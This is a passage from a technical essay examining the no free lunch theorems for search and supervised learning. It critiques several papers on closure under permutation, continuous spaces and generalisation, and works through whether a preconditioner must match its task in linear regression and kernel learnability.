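4. A fixed order that covers every point reveals the whole function, so a scores 1 on f alone and b scores 1 on g alone. Their average scores are p(f) and p(g), which differ.

The same argument proves half of the sharpened theorem. If a set contains f but not its shuffle g, then p(f) is positive and p(g) is 0.

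In the three-point example from the original theorem, algorithm A beat B when the function with costs 1, 0, 1 was likelier than the other seven. That distribution breaks the condition, because 1, 0, 1 has the same histogram as 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 but a higher probability. If those three functions instead have probability 0.2 each and the other five have 0.08 each, the distribution meets the condition without being uniform, and A and B both succeed with probability 0.72.

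Almost no distributions meet the condition. A distribution over the 16 functions consists of 16 probabilities that add up to 1, so it has 15 free numbers. If the probabilities have to be equal within each of the five classes, only four free numbers remain. The distributions that meet the condition therefore form a four-dimensional region in a 15-dimensional space. This region has no volume, just as a line in a room has no volume. It is said to have measure zero, which means that a distribution chosen at random from the whole space falls in it with probability zero.

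The caveat about counting closed sets applies here too, because the distribution of real problems is not chosen at random. An algorithm's average score also changes smoothly with the probabilities, so algorithms nearly tie under a distribution close to one that meets the condition.

### The dispute over the uniform average

Igel and Toussaint conclude that the conditions for all algorithms to perform equally well on average "can not be expected to be fulfilled". Wolpert and Macready had conceded this in 1997, when they wrote that no class of problems a practitioner faces will have a uniform distribution over all functions. But they argued that a non-uniform distribution is not by itself a reason to prefer any particular algorithm. The practitioner has to know the structure of the problems and choose an algorithm that reflects it.

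They supported this by averaging over distributions as well as functions. Take eight possible worlds for the three-point example, each with a non-uniform distribution. In each world a different function has probability 0.3 and the other seven have 0.1 each. In one world A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, in another these are reversed, and in the remaining six they tie. Someone who knows that one function is more likely than the rest, but not which one, expects both algorithms to succeed with probability 0.75.

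The general result follows from the inner-product formula, which expresses an algorithm's performance as a weighted sum of the probabilities p(f). Averaging evenly over all distributions gives every function the same probability, which is the uniform distribution. All algorithms perform equally under that distribution, so they also perform equally on average over all distributions. Wolpert and Macready took this to mean that the uniform distribution is "typical" for the purpose of distinguishing algorithms, not a pathological exception.

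The word "typical" is too strong. The measure-zero result means that, under almost every distribution, some pair of algorithms performs differently. These differences cancel in the average over distributions because each distribution that favours algorithm A has a mirror image that favours algorithm B. That average is itself uniform, so anyone who refuses to treat all functions as equally likely can refuse to treat all distributions as equally likely on the same grounds.

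The two results are compatible, however. Igel and Toussaint show that for almost any distribution of problems, some algorithm does better than another on some measure. Wolpert and Macready show that this fact alone does not identify the better algorithm. Igel and Toussaint accept this, and write that breaking the theorem's condition ensures only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

A limit on steepness is more useful than non-uniformity alone, because methods such as hill descending can exploit it if they use the right definition of a neighbour. An algorithm that treats bit strings as neighbours when they differ in one bit may gain little if the costs vary smoothly with the numbers the strings encode.

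Wolpert and Macready also claim that if practitioners know something about their problem but do not build it into the algorithm, the distribution is "effectively uniform", and there are no formal assurances that the algorithm will work. They are right about the lack of assurances, but the algorithm can still work, because it can match its problems without anyone knowing their distribution. The practical dispute is therefore about which non-uniform distribution describes real problems. One candidate is the universal distribution, which favours functions that short programs can compute.

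### An experiment with recombined functions

An experiment could measure how much algorithms differ in performance on a benchmark that is not closed under permutation. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, looked for such differences but used all 16 functions with four points and two costs, which form a closed set. The algorithms were the 24 possible fixed orders for visiting the four points. Efficiency ranged from 1, for finding a 0 at the first evaluation, to 0, for needing all four. Every order took 30 evaluations in total across the 16 functions, a mean efficiency of 0.71, which is the exact tie that the theorem requires.

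Sroka then left out the two constant functions and replaced the other 14 with sums and differences of functions from the same set. For example, 0010 + 1001 gives 1011. Two benchmarks built this way had mean efficiencies 0.33 and 0.34 lower than the original's. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same mean, gave F = 110.68 and a p-value of about 4 × 10^−44. Sroka concludes that the tie can fail locally when researchers recombine test functions, even if they start from a closed set.

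The experiment does not support that conclusion. Its analysis of variance pools all 24 orders and compares benchmarks, whereas the theorem is about differences between algorithms on the same benchmark. A benchmark on which every algorithm scored lower would produce the same statistic even if the algorithms remained tied.

The recombined functions aren't new functions either. Nearly every combination in the published lists equals the function it replaces, so a search algorithm that only looks up costs behaves the same on 0010 + 1001 as on 1011. But Sroka reports that the order 1, 3, 4, 2 needs three evaluations on the sum and four on 1011. Three equals the sum of the order's separate results on 0010 (one evaluation) and 1001 (two). Subtraction has the same problem. Sroka reports a large drop in efficiency for 1100 − 0100 under 16 of the 24 orders. These are the orders that need equally many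 evaluations on 1100 and 0100, so subtracting the counts gives zero. But 1100 − 0100 is 1000, and all 16 orders find a 0 on it at the first evaluation. The shifts therefore appear to come from arithmetic on the evaluation counts, not from running the algorithms on the recombined functions.

Sroka also ran simulations on larger problems, with sizes from 10 to 100 and a budget of four evaluations. At size 30, the best and worst orders differed by 22 to 30 percentage points. The functions came from three groups: balanced functions, with about as many 0s as 1s; strongly unbalanced functions, with at least 91% of their costs equal; and symmetric functions, whose cost depends only on the number of 1s in the input. Shuffling the costs doesn't change how many of them are 0, so the balanced and unbalanced groups are closed, and all orders must tie over each complete group. The gaps Sroka found in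 those two groups must come from the small samples, with about 16 functions per group at sizes 10 and 30, five at size 50 and one at size 100. Only the symmetric group isn't closed, and its samples were just as small.

### Algorithms that revisit points

Many practical algorithms revisit points, which the theorem does not allow. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, showed that revisiting breaks closure. A search that returns to a point is equivalent to a search without repeats over a larger space, in which that point has a duplicate with the same cost. Suppose there are three points and two possible costs. If point 1 has a duplicate, the enlarged space has four points and 16 possible functions, but only the eight that give point 1 and its duplicate equal costs can occur. Shuffling can give the two points different costs, so these eight functions are not closed under shuffling.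 Duplicates also arise when an algorithm works on encoded solutions and several codes stand for the same solution.

Marshall and Hinton point out that a broken condition implies only that at least one pair of algorithms differs on at least one performance measure, and the difference may be tiny or the measure irrelevant. They therefore asked how likely two randomly chosen algorithms are to be indistinguishable, and derived an upper bound that shrinks quickly as the number of revisits grows. With ten points, half of which share the most common cost, the bound is 55% for one revisit and 8% for five. The bound concerns the sequences of costs that the algorithms can produce, so it doesn't show which algorithm is better.

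To rank algorithms, Marshall and Hinton restricted the performance measure. A "sensible" measure depends only on the set of distinct costs the algorithm has found, and finding more of them never lowers the score. Under any such measure, visiting the points in random order without repeats is expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen algorithm that revisits points. This holds for any distribution over any set of functions, whether or not the set is closed under permutation. If exactly one of three points has a cost of 0, two random visits find it with probability 0.67 without repeats, but 0.56 with repeats allowed, because the second visit repeats the first a third of the time.

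The average here runs over algorithms instead of functions, so the result concerns an algorithm about which the user knows nothing. A particular revisiting algorithm that suits its problems can still beat random enumeration easily. Marshall and Hinton nevertheless infer from the result that if an algorithm beats random enumeration on one set of problems, and the user has no information about how a second set is related to the first, the user should expect the algorithm to do worse than enumeration on the second. They admit that people usually know something about the relation. They recommend comparing new algorithms with random search without repeats, which takes little computation and which few researchers used as a baseline at the time.

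### Continuous search spaces

The results so far assume that X and Y are finite. Many problems have continuous variables, and whether the theorem holds for them depends on what counts as a tie.

Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, removed probability from the theorem. Under their definition, two algorithms tie if they produce the same complete collection of cost sequences over a set of functions. The sharpened theorem then extends to infinite spaces of any size for algorithms they call efficient, meaning those that cover the whole space in the shortest possible ordering. A search of the whole numbers that tries every odd number before any even number is not efficient, because it never reaches 2 in a finite number of steps. If performance depends only on a finite number of evaluations, this restriction is unnecessary, and all algorithms tie on every closed set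 of functions over an infinite space.

In 2010, Auger and Teytaud reached the opposite conclusion using a probabilistic framework. They proved that the no free lunch theorem typically does not hold in continuous spaces. Rowe and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of that work, argued that this failure reflects the probabilistic framework more than the underlying symmetry.

In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014) worked out when algorithms still tie on random functions that assign a real number to each point between 0 and 1. They count algorithms as tied if any two have the same probability of finding any given sequence of costs. This happens for two kinds of random function. In one, the cost at every point is an independent draw from the same distribution. In the other, the function is constant at a random height, so there is nothing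 to search for. The independent draws are useless as a model of a real problem. If they come from a bell curve, for example, the function almost certainly has no lowest value, because it falls below any given number somewhere in the interval.

Alabert and colleagues then require the random function to be measurable, which means roughly that it is regular enough for integrals over the interval to make sense. This excludes the independent draws. If the costs also have finite variance, only the constant functions remain.

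Algorithms can begin with any two points, so if all algorithms tie, the correlation between the costs at two different points must be the same for every pair, however close or far apart. Measurability forces this correlation to approach 1 as the points get closer. The correlation must then be 1 for all pairs, so every point has the same cost. For any other measurable random function with finite variance, some algorithms outperform others on some performance measure.

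The difference between these results comes from arbitrary shuffling. The sets that Rowe and colleagues study contain every shuffle of their members, and a shuffle of a continuous interval can turn a smooth function into one so irregular that it has no integral. If we require a well-behaved probability distribution over functions, we exclude those shuffles and lose the symmetry.

Alabert and colleagues accept Auger and Teytaud's theorem but say that its proof has a gap, because at one point it confuses the randomness of the function with the randomness of the algorithm. Their own result requires algorithms to tie on every possible performance measure, including contrived ones, though most users care only about the lowest cost found. More random functions might satisfy the weaker requirement of a tie on that measure alone, but Alabert and colleagues leave open which ones do.

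## Does the theorem prove that a preconditioner must match its task?

### Where the claim comes from

The claim grew out of a result about linear regression. In 2020 Amari and colleagues worked out which fixed preconditioner minimizes one part of the test error when a linear model has more parameters than examples. The best choice depends on which input directions carry the teacher's signal, which people who train models usually don't know. They remarked that one could read the result as "a no-free-lunch characterization" of choosing a preconditioner in advance, but they used the phrase loosely and cited nothing by Wolpert.

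Five years later, Yoshida and Nitanda supplied the reference to the 1997 theorem. (Nitanda is an author of both papers.) In their introduction, they credit Amari and colleagues with the idea that the bias must match the task, and describe it as "aligning with" the theorem. In their appendix, they make a narrower claim, that alignment between the preconditioner and the labels is essential for good generalisation in overparameterised linear models. They also cite Liu and others (2025), who found that the best preconditioner depends on the test distribution when test and training inputs are distributed differently. Neither their paper nor the one by Amari and colleagues uses the theorem to derive the claim that the bias must match the task.

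Other authors have relied more heavily on the theorem. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced hand-designed update rules with a small neural network that had learned to produce parameter updates. They cite Wolpert and Macready's theorem for combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best member of a finite set, and infer that, in general, specialising in a subclass of problems is the only way to improve performance. In one experiment they trained their optimiser on a digit classifier with 20 hidden units. It then beat Adam and other standard optimisers on that network, on one with 40 units and on one with two hidden layers, but it failed when the units used a different activation function. The theorem gives no reason to expect this particular failure, although it looks like a result of specialisation. The theorem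 requires worse performance on some problems, but these need not include training another common type of network.

*Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) makes the same inference in almost the same words, but without the restriction to combinatorial optimisation. The thesis cites the 1997 paper for a statement about "all possible learning tasks", which are the subject of a different theorem that Wolpert alone published in 1996. Raymond sensibly cautions that the balance holds only on average over all tasks, that the tasks people care about are highly structured, and that the theorem offers no way to identify a suitable bias.

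### Three claims that sound alike

It helps to separate three claims, where a target is the true function that a model is meant to learn:

- No universal winner: no preconditioner is best for every conceivable target.
- The tie: all preconditioners do equally well on average if every target is equally likely.
- The matching claim: a preconditioner helps on a given task only if it matches that task.

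No preconditioner is best for every task. Suppose two preconditioners lead a linear model to different perfect fits of the same training data, and the true rule is the fit that the first one reaches. That rule agrees with every training label, so training does not change, and the first preconditioner has zero test error while the second does not. If the true rule is the other fit, the result is reversed.

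The claim of a tie has the same form as the 1997 theorem, so it is the one the theorem could support directly, if preconditioned training meets the theorem's conditions. A tie would also rule out a universal winner, because a preconditioner that did better on one target would have to do worse on others.

The matching claim is about a single task, whereas the theorem is about a sum over all functions. The sum would come out the same if a preconditioner's successes had nothing in common that anyone would call a match. The claim also depends on what "match" means. If it only means that the preconditioner does well on the task, the claim is true by definition and needs no theorem. Yoshida and Nitanda mean something more specific, namely that the directions the preconditioner emphasises are the ones that carry the teacher's signal. In this sense the claim could be false, and as stated it is too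 strong even for linear regression:

- A preconditioner can speed up training without matching the teacher. The curvature of the loss in linear regression depends only on the inputs, so a preconditioner that inverts the curvature speeds up training whatever the labels are.
- Amari and colleagues also prove that the part of the test error caused by noisy labels is smallest under NGD, whatever the teacher.

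### Testing the inference step by step

The argument from the 1997 theorem would be that training is a search for a low loss, and all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all cost functions, so a preconditioner that does better on some tasks must do worse on others. Its value would therefore depend on the task.

The first problem is that Wolpert and Macready judge an algorithm by the costs it finds, while people who say that one preconditioner generalises better than another are often comparing solutions with the same training loss. In the earlier two-parameter example, all three preconditioners reached zero training loss, so they tied on the lowest cost found, but their test errors differed widely.

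Treating the test error as the cost does not repair this, because an optimiser never evaluates the test error and so is not a search algorithm for that cost function. The theorem does apply if each point of the search space is itself an optimiser, whose cost is the test error it produces. But it then compares ways of deciding which optimiser to try next, not the optimisers themselves.

The second problem is that training uses gradients. A search algorithm in the theorem receives one number per evaluation, while a gradient provides one number per parameter, describing how the loss changes nearby. Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take seven billion extra evaluations for a model with seven billion parameters. Backpropagation, the standard method, uses the formula for the loss to compute the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few evaluations. Branch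 and bound falls outside the theorem for a similar reason.

Gradients are useful only if the loss is smooth, and smoothness by itself can break the tie. Suppose that the curvature of a function never exceeds K in size in any direction, and let g be the gradient at the current point. Then:

- the step −g/K lowers the loss by at least |g|²/(2K)
- the step +g/K raises the loss by at least |g|²/(2K)

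After one step from the same point, gradient descent is therefore ahead of gradient ascent on every function of this kind, unless the gradient is zero. Hill climbing and hill descending tie over all functions, but this class contains no functions on which ascent does better. Restricting the functions to smooth ones can thus be enough for one method to do better every time, though this doesn't show that one preconditioner is better than another. Andrychowicz and colleagues are right that better performance requires restricting the problems to a subclass, but that subclass can be as broad as all functions with limited curvature.

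The third problem is that the set of neural network loss functions is not closed under permutation. Swapping two hidden units in a network with one hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so the two parameter settings have the same loss on every dataset (apart from rounding errors). Shuffling the values of a loss function among the parameter settings can give these two settings different losses, which no dataset could produce. Marshall and Hinton's duplicated points broke closure in the same way.

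*From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on automated algorithm design, goes further and states that classes of continuous functions cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions. That is too sweeping, since Rowe and colleagues extended a version of the theorem to infinite spaces. But their version also requires closure, which differentiable losses don't have. Without closure, the theorem no longer proves that preconditioners tie, but that doesn't show which of them is better, or when.

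### The theorem about generalisation

The no free lunch theorem for supervised learning, from Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), does concern new data. A learner here is any rule that turns a training set into a predictor, whether it uses gradients, second derivatives or anything else, so the objection about gradients doesn't apply. Wolpert measures off-training-set error, which counts only errors on inputs outside the training set. In the simplest case, given by the reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems*, the labels contain no noise and the score is the misclassification rate, the share of inputs labelled wrongly. All learners then have the same average off-training-set error over all possible labellings.

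Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tried six kinds, none of them tasty, and has to predict the other two. There are four ways to label those two, and the table gives the share of wrong predictions for three learners:

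| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Predicts not tasty, not tasty | Predicts not tasty, tasty | Predicts tasty, tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Not tasty, tasty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tasty, not tasty | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tasty, tasty | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average, all four equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average, first row 0.7 and the others 0.1 each | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

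If all four labellings are equally likely, a learner that extends the pattern does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite. Each unseen kind is tasty in half of the labellings, so any prediction about it is wrong half the time. The same reasoning works for any number of unseen inputs. With three unseen inputs there are eight labellings, and any learner makes zero errors on one labelling, one error on three, two errors on three and three errors on one.

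A network trained with GD, Adam or Muon is a learner in this sense. The 1996 theorem therefore proves that different preconditioners have the same classification error on unseen inputs, averaged over all labellings. It is the appropriate theorem to cite for this result.

However, the tie depends on how errors are counted, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note. Suppose each new input's label is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the score is the squared error. A predictor that outputs h then has an average error of 1 + h², so the learner whose outputs are closer to zero has the lower average error. In the example with two parameters, the average error on new inputs is 1.20 for the solution GD reaches, 1.31 for the solution with P = diag(4, 1), and 1.25 for (0, 0.5).

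More generally, Amari and colleagues point out that in linear regression NGD ends at the perfect fit with the smallest average squared output over the distribution of inputs. If the labels of new inputs are coin flips, NGD therefore has a lower average test error than any fixed preconditioner that ends at a different fit. In the example, the inputs vary equally in all directions, so NGD is the same as GD. The claim about preconditioners grew out of linear regression with squared error, where a uniform average over labels favours NGD instead of making all preconditioners equal.

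### Is a flat average reasonable?

The tie between learners requires all labellings to be equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and others, who argued in 1995 that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under this assumption, however many bowls someone has tried, the next new kind is as likely to be tasty as not. We can therefore learn little about the real world from a result that all learners are equal there.

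Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore prefer a weaker statement that doesn't need the flat average. For every learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the textbook version they cite, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, any learner that sees at most half of all possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter on some task where another learner makes no errors. That other learner may be one that always outputs the same function, which happens to be right for this task. This result is the supervised counterpart of the claim that there is no universal winner, and it shows that every learner that uses only data needs an inductive bias.

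They then ask why anyone should prefer standard methods to absurd ones. Their answer is that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is a set of candidate functions chosen by the user. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate with the fewest training errors. If F is a finite set of candidates and the n training examples are independent draws from one source, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

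√(ln |F| / 2n)

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this margin is about 2.6 percentage points, whatever the source of the data. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the justification for picking the candidate with the fewest training errors as model-relative. It holds for any set of candidates, but the choice of set still needs justifying. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) accepts this analysis but stresses that no set of candidates has an absolute justification.

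This defence doesn't extend easily to preconditioners. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 candidates, and the bound falls below 50 percentage points only with more than about 44 million examples. With fewer, many candidates may fit the training data perfectly. Empirical risk minimisation breaks such ties by an arbitrary rule, whereas in a neural network the optimiser breaks them. The optimiser's bias is therefore not part of the model the user chose. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that method and model are much harder to separate in deep learning.

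Another of their examples is more useful here. Suppose a user trains m learners on half of the n examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. The expected error of the chosen learner exceeds the lowest expected error among the m learners by at most

√(ln m / n)

If the learners are the same network trained with 20 different preconditioners and n is 10,000, the difference is at most about 1.7 percentage points. This bound holds for any task whose examples are drawn independently from one source, even if the user doesn't know which directions carry the signal. It covers only the candidates the user has tried, and it fails if new inputs come from a different source.

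Testing on held-out data also rests on an assumption, that success on one part of the data is a guide to success on the rest. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues more broadly that learning requires both an inductive bias and a meta-inductive bias, and that neither experience nor evolution can supply the latter. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise concede that a full justification leads back to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past.

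### What Wolpert thinks the theorems are for

In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert argues that there is no formal reason to choose the learner that does best on held-out data over the one that does worst, unless one assumes something about which problems are likely. He objects that guarantees like the ones above hold the true function fixed and average over training sets, although in practice the training set is known and the function is not. He also objects that many of them count errors on inputs the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting errors on all inputs often gives almost the same result in practice as counting them only on unseen inputs.

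The guarantees and the theorem can both be true, because under a flat average even the best classifier is barely better than chance. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs with random labels, and a million candidate classifiers. On average, the best candidate is right on at most about 50.3% of the inputs, and the worst on at least about 49.7%. Empirical risk minimisation still comes close to the best candidate, but this gives it almost no advantage over guessing.

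The disagreement is about who must justify their assumptions about the distribution of problems. Wolpert argued in 1996 that the user of an algorithm must show that the actual distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must first justify the flat distribution, or indeed any distribution over learning problems. In the 2020 chapter, Wolpert uses the flat distribution only as a tool for finding hidden assumptions, since any proof that one learner is better than another on unseen inputs has to favour some problems over others. He accepts that scientists prefer held-out testing and that this must reflect some implicit distribution over problems. He adds that this distribution is hard to write down, but that "nobody debates" it.

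Wolpert also gives a formula for supervised learning that corresponds to the inner product for search. Let d be the training set, f a possible true function, h a possible predictor and c a level of error on unseen inputs. Then

P(c | d) = ∫ df dh P(h | d) P(f | d) M_{c,d}(f, h)

P(h | d) describes the learner, which may involve randomness, and P(f | d) describes how likely each function is to be the true one, given the training set. M indicates whether h has error c when f is true. A learner does well when the predictors it tends to produce are close to the functions that are likely to be true. In the last row of the oatmeal table, for example, the learner that predicts the most likely labelling does best.

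This formula is a better basis for the claim about preconditioners than the 1997 theorem, because it concerns errors on new data and makes precise the idea that a learner succeeds by matching its problems. But it compares whole predictors with whole functions, while Yoshida and Nitanda's alignment compares the directions a preconditioner emphasises with the directions that carry the signal. Connecting the two requires showing that emphasising the right directions leads to predictors closer to the truth.

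The citation is therefore best understood as an analogy. Yoshida and Nitanda's claim is consistent with the 1997 theorem, as they write, but so is the opposite claim. One optimiser could beat all others on every task that people ever meet without violating the theorem, because it could do worse on patternless functions. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) makes this point about learners. Its author knows of no theoretical reason why one common method could not always beat another when learning is possible. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026), a study of how shallow networks find structure in data, likewise notes that the theorem for supervised learning allows many important problems to have structure that training can discover.

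The claim that a preconditioner must match its task therefore needs its own evidence, and researchers must measure alignment separately from performance. Otherwise any success would count as a match. Measuring alignment separately is easy when the researcher has built the teacher, but Yoshida and Nitanda acknowledge that alignment is difficult to characterise fully before training.

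## Which preconditioner generalises best in linear regression?

In linear regression, a short formula gives the solution that any fixed preconditioner reaches, so we can test exactly whether a preconditioner must match its task. The best preconditioner depends on where the teacher's signal lies and how noisy the labels are.

### The solution for a fixed preconditioner

A linear model with d parameters θ predicts θ·x for an input x. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let y be the list of labels. When d is larger than n, many settings of θ satisfy Xθ = y and so fit the data perfectly.

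The gradient of the squared loss is a multiple of Xᵀ(Xθ − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each preconditioned step is P times such a sum, so training that starts from zero always has θ = PXᵀa for some list a of n weights. At a perfect fit, XPXᵀa = y. Solving for a gives the endpoint:

θ̂ = P Xᵀ (X P Xᵀ)⁻¹ y

The learning rate does not appear in the formula. Amari and colleagues note that momentum and random batches leave the endpoint unchanged too, because every step is still P times a sum of training inputs.

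The same facts show why θ̂ has the smallest θᵀP⁻¹θ of all perfect fits. Let θ′ be another perfect fit, so that X(θ′ − θ̂) = 0. Since P⁻¹θ̂ = Xᵀa, the product (θ′ − θ̂)ᵀP⁻¹θ̂ is also 0. The difference between the two fits is therefore at right angles to θ̂ when P⁻¹ measures lengths and angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

θ′ᵀP⁻¹θ′ = θ̂ᵀP⁻¹θ̂ + (θ′ − θ̂)ᵀP⁻¹(θ′ − θ̂)

The last term is positive, so every other perfect fit has a larger value.

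### Two teachers and one training input

Suppose a linear model has two parameters and is trained on one input, x = (2, 1), with a noiseless label. The coordinates of new inputs are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, so their covariance is Σ = diag(4, 1). Gradient descent (GD) uses the preconditioner P = I. Natural gradient descent (NGD) uses P = Σ⁻¹ = diag(1/4, 1), which is also called whitening because it has the same effect as running GD on inputs rescaled to vary equally in all directions.

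If the teacher is (1, 0), the label is 2. GD moves along (2, 1) and stops at (0.8, 0.4). Its parameters are off by −0.2 and 0.4, so its average squared error on new inputs is 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 = 0.32. NGD moves along (0.5, 1), stops at (0.5, 1) and has an error of 2.00. The same calculation for the teacher (0, 1) completes the table:

| Preconditioner | Error, teacher (1, 0) | Error, teacher (0, 1) | Average |
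|---|---|---|---|
| I (GD) | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| diag(1/4, 1) (NGD) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Each of the two methods has the lower error on one teacher, as we would expect if no preconditioner is best for every target. But their average errors differ.

No preconditioner has a lower average error than GD over these two teachers. Every fixed P gives a solution v·y, where y is the label and v is a pair of numbers with 2v₁ + v₂ = 1. The error is 8v₂² for the teacher (1, 0) and 8v₁² for the teacher (0, 1), so the average is 4(v₁² + v₂²). This average is lowest when v is as short as possible, and GD gives the shortest v, (0.4, 0.2).

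This result depends on giving both teachers the same length. The teacher (1, 0) produces labels with variance 4, and the teacher (0, 1) produces labels with variance 1. If we replace (1, 0) with (1/2, 0), both label variances are 1. The errors on the shortened teacher are a quarter of what they were, so GD now averages 0.68 and NGD averages 0.50. GD does better when the average treats parameters evenly and NGD does better when it treats outputs evenly, and there is no mathematical reason to call either average neutral.

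### A total that no preconditioner can change

Although the errors do not tie, something else does. With noise-free labels, y = Xθ\*, where θ\* is the teacher, so the solution is θ̂ = Hθ\* with

H = P Xᵀ (X P Xᵀ)⁻¹ X

H is a projection, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, because if θ̂ were the teacher, training would return θ̂. Its rank is n because θ̂ depends on the teacher only through n labels. The trace of a projection, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals its rank, so the trace of H is n for every P.

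Each diagonal entry of H is the share of one parameter that training recovers when all the teacher's other parameters are zero. In the example, GD recovers 0.8 of the teacher (1, 0) and 0.2 of the teacher (0, 1). NGD recovers 0.5 of each. For both methods, the shares add up to 1, the number of training examples. A preconditioner can thus change how much training recovers in each direction, but not the total.

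The error can still differ because it depends on the square of the missing part and also includes signal that ends up in the wrong parameter. When the teacher is (1, 0), GD's solution has 0.4 in a parameter that should be zero, which accounts for half of its error.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of this result for kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. Preconditioned linear regression is the special case with the kernel xᵀPx′. Kernel regression also describes some very wide neural networks, so the result extends beyond linear models.

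Simon and colleagues call their conserved quantity learnability. It is the average, over all inputs, of the target multiplied by the prediction, where the target is scaled so that its average square is 1 and the model is trained on the target's values at n inputs. Learnability is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction unrelated to the target. Simon and colleagues proved that, for any kernel, learnability adds up to exactly n over any complete set of orthogonal target functions. If the training loss penalises large solutions, the total is less than n. They checked this on ten points around a circle, with ten orthogonal targets. The total was exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for wide networks with various depths and activation functions.

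Simon and colleagues describe their theorem as a stronger version of Wolpert's 1996 theorem because it averages over only one set of orthogonal functions instead of all possible functions. It is stronger in that respect, but it fixes the average learnability, not the average error. They also show that the expected error is at least (1 − learnability)². If there are many more orthogonal targets than examples, most targets must therefore have low learnability and high error, so no kernel can do well on all of them.

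Their estimate of the test error makes the difference between learnability and error easy to see. For noise-free labels and a target i that is one of the kernel's own basic patterns (its eigenfunctions), with learnability Lᵢ, the error is about

(1 − Lᵢ)² × n / (n − Σⱼ Lⱼ²)

The estimate treats the kernel's features as if they were Gaussian, and it agrees closely with experiments on synthetic data and on small image datasets. To illustrate it, take ten targets and five examples, and compare a kernel that spreads learnability evenly with one that favours five of the targets:

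| Kernel | Learnability | Error on the five favoured targets | Error on the other five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 for all ten | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uneven | 0.8 for five, 0.2 for five | 0.125 | 2.00 | 1.06 |

Both kernels have a total learnability of 5. The uneven kernel has a quarter of the even kernel's error on its favoured targets but four times the error on the others, where it does worse than always predicting zero (an error of 1). The uneven kernel has the lower expected error only if more than 80% of tasks have favoured targets. In linear regression, the even kernel corresponds to natural gradient descent (NGD), which gives the model inputs that vary equally in all directions.

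### The best preconditioner when the labels have no noise

Amari and colleagues split the test error into a variance term, which is the error caused by label noise, and a bias term, which is the error that would remain without noise. (This statistical "bias" is a systematic error, not an inductive bias.) They treat the teacher as random, with mean zero and covariance Σ_θ, a matrix that describes the average signal in each direction. They show that the preconditioner P = Σ_θ minimises the bias term.

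They proved it in the limit where n and d grow together, for preconditioners that have the same eigenvectors as the input covariance. A textbook argument about linear estimation gives the result without either restriction.

1. Training without noise reveals y = Xθ\*. We want the best estimate of θ\* among those that depend linearly on y.
2. The covariance between θ\* and y is Σ_θXᵀ, and the covariance of y is XΣ_θXᵀ.
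3. The best linear estimate is the first of these matrices times the inverse of the second, times y. That is Σ_θXᵀ(XΣ_θXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is the formula for θ̂ with P = Σ_θ.
4. The error of this estimate is uncorrelated with y. Any other linear estimate differs from it by some linear function of y, and this difference adds its own variance to the error.

The argument holds however the errors in different directions are weighted, so the best P does not depend on the input covariance. It explains the averages over the two teachers, which are equally likely. When both have length 1, Σ_θ is a multiple of the identity, and GD is best. When both produce labels of variance 1, Σ_θ is a multiple of diag(1/4, 1), and NGD is best.

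Amari and colleagues called this result a no-free-lunch characterisation. A confident guess at Σ_θ can produce a large error. With P = diag(1, ε) and ε close to zero, the error on the teacher (1, 0) is almost zero, but the error on the teacher (0, 1) is close to 2. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

To see when GD has a lower bias term than NGD, Amari and colleagues consider teachers whose covariance is a power of the input covariance, Σ_θ = Σ^r. At r = 0 the teacher's parameters are equally large in all directions. At r = −1 they are larger in the directions where the inputs vary less, to exactly the extent that makes every direction contribute equally to the labels. Applied to the example, with the teacher's first parameter having variance 4^r and its second having variance 1, this gives the following average errors, each halved to match the table of two teachers:

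| r | GD, P = I | P = Σ^(−1/2) | NGD, P = Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 2.22 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| −1/2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

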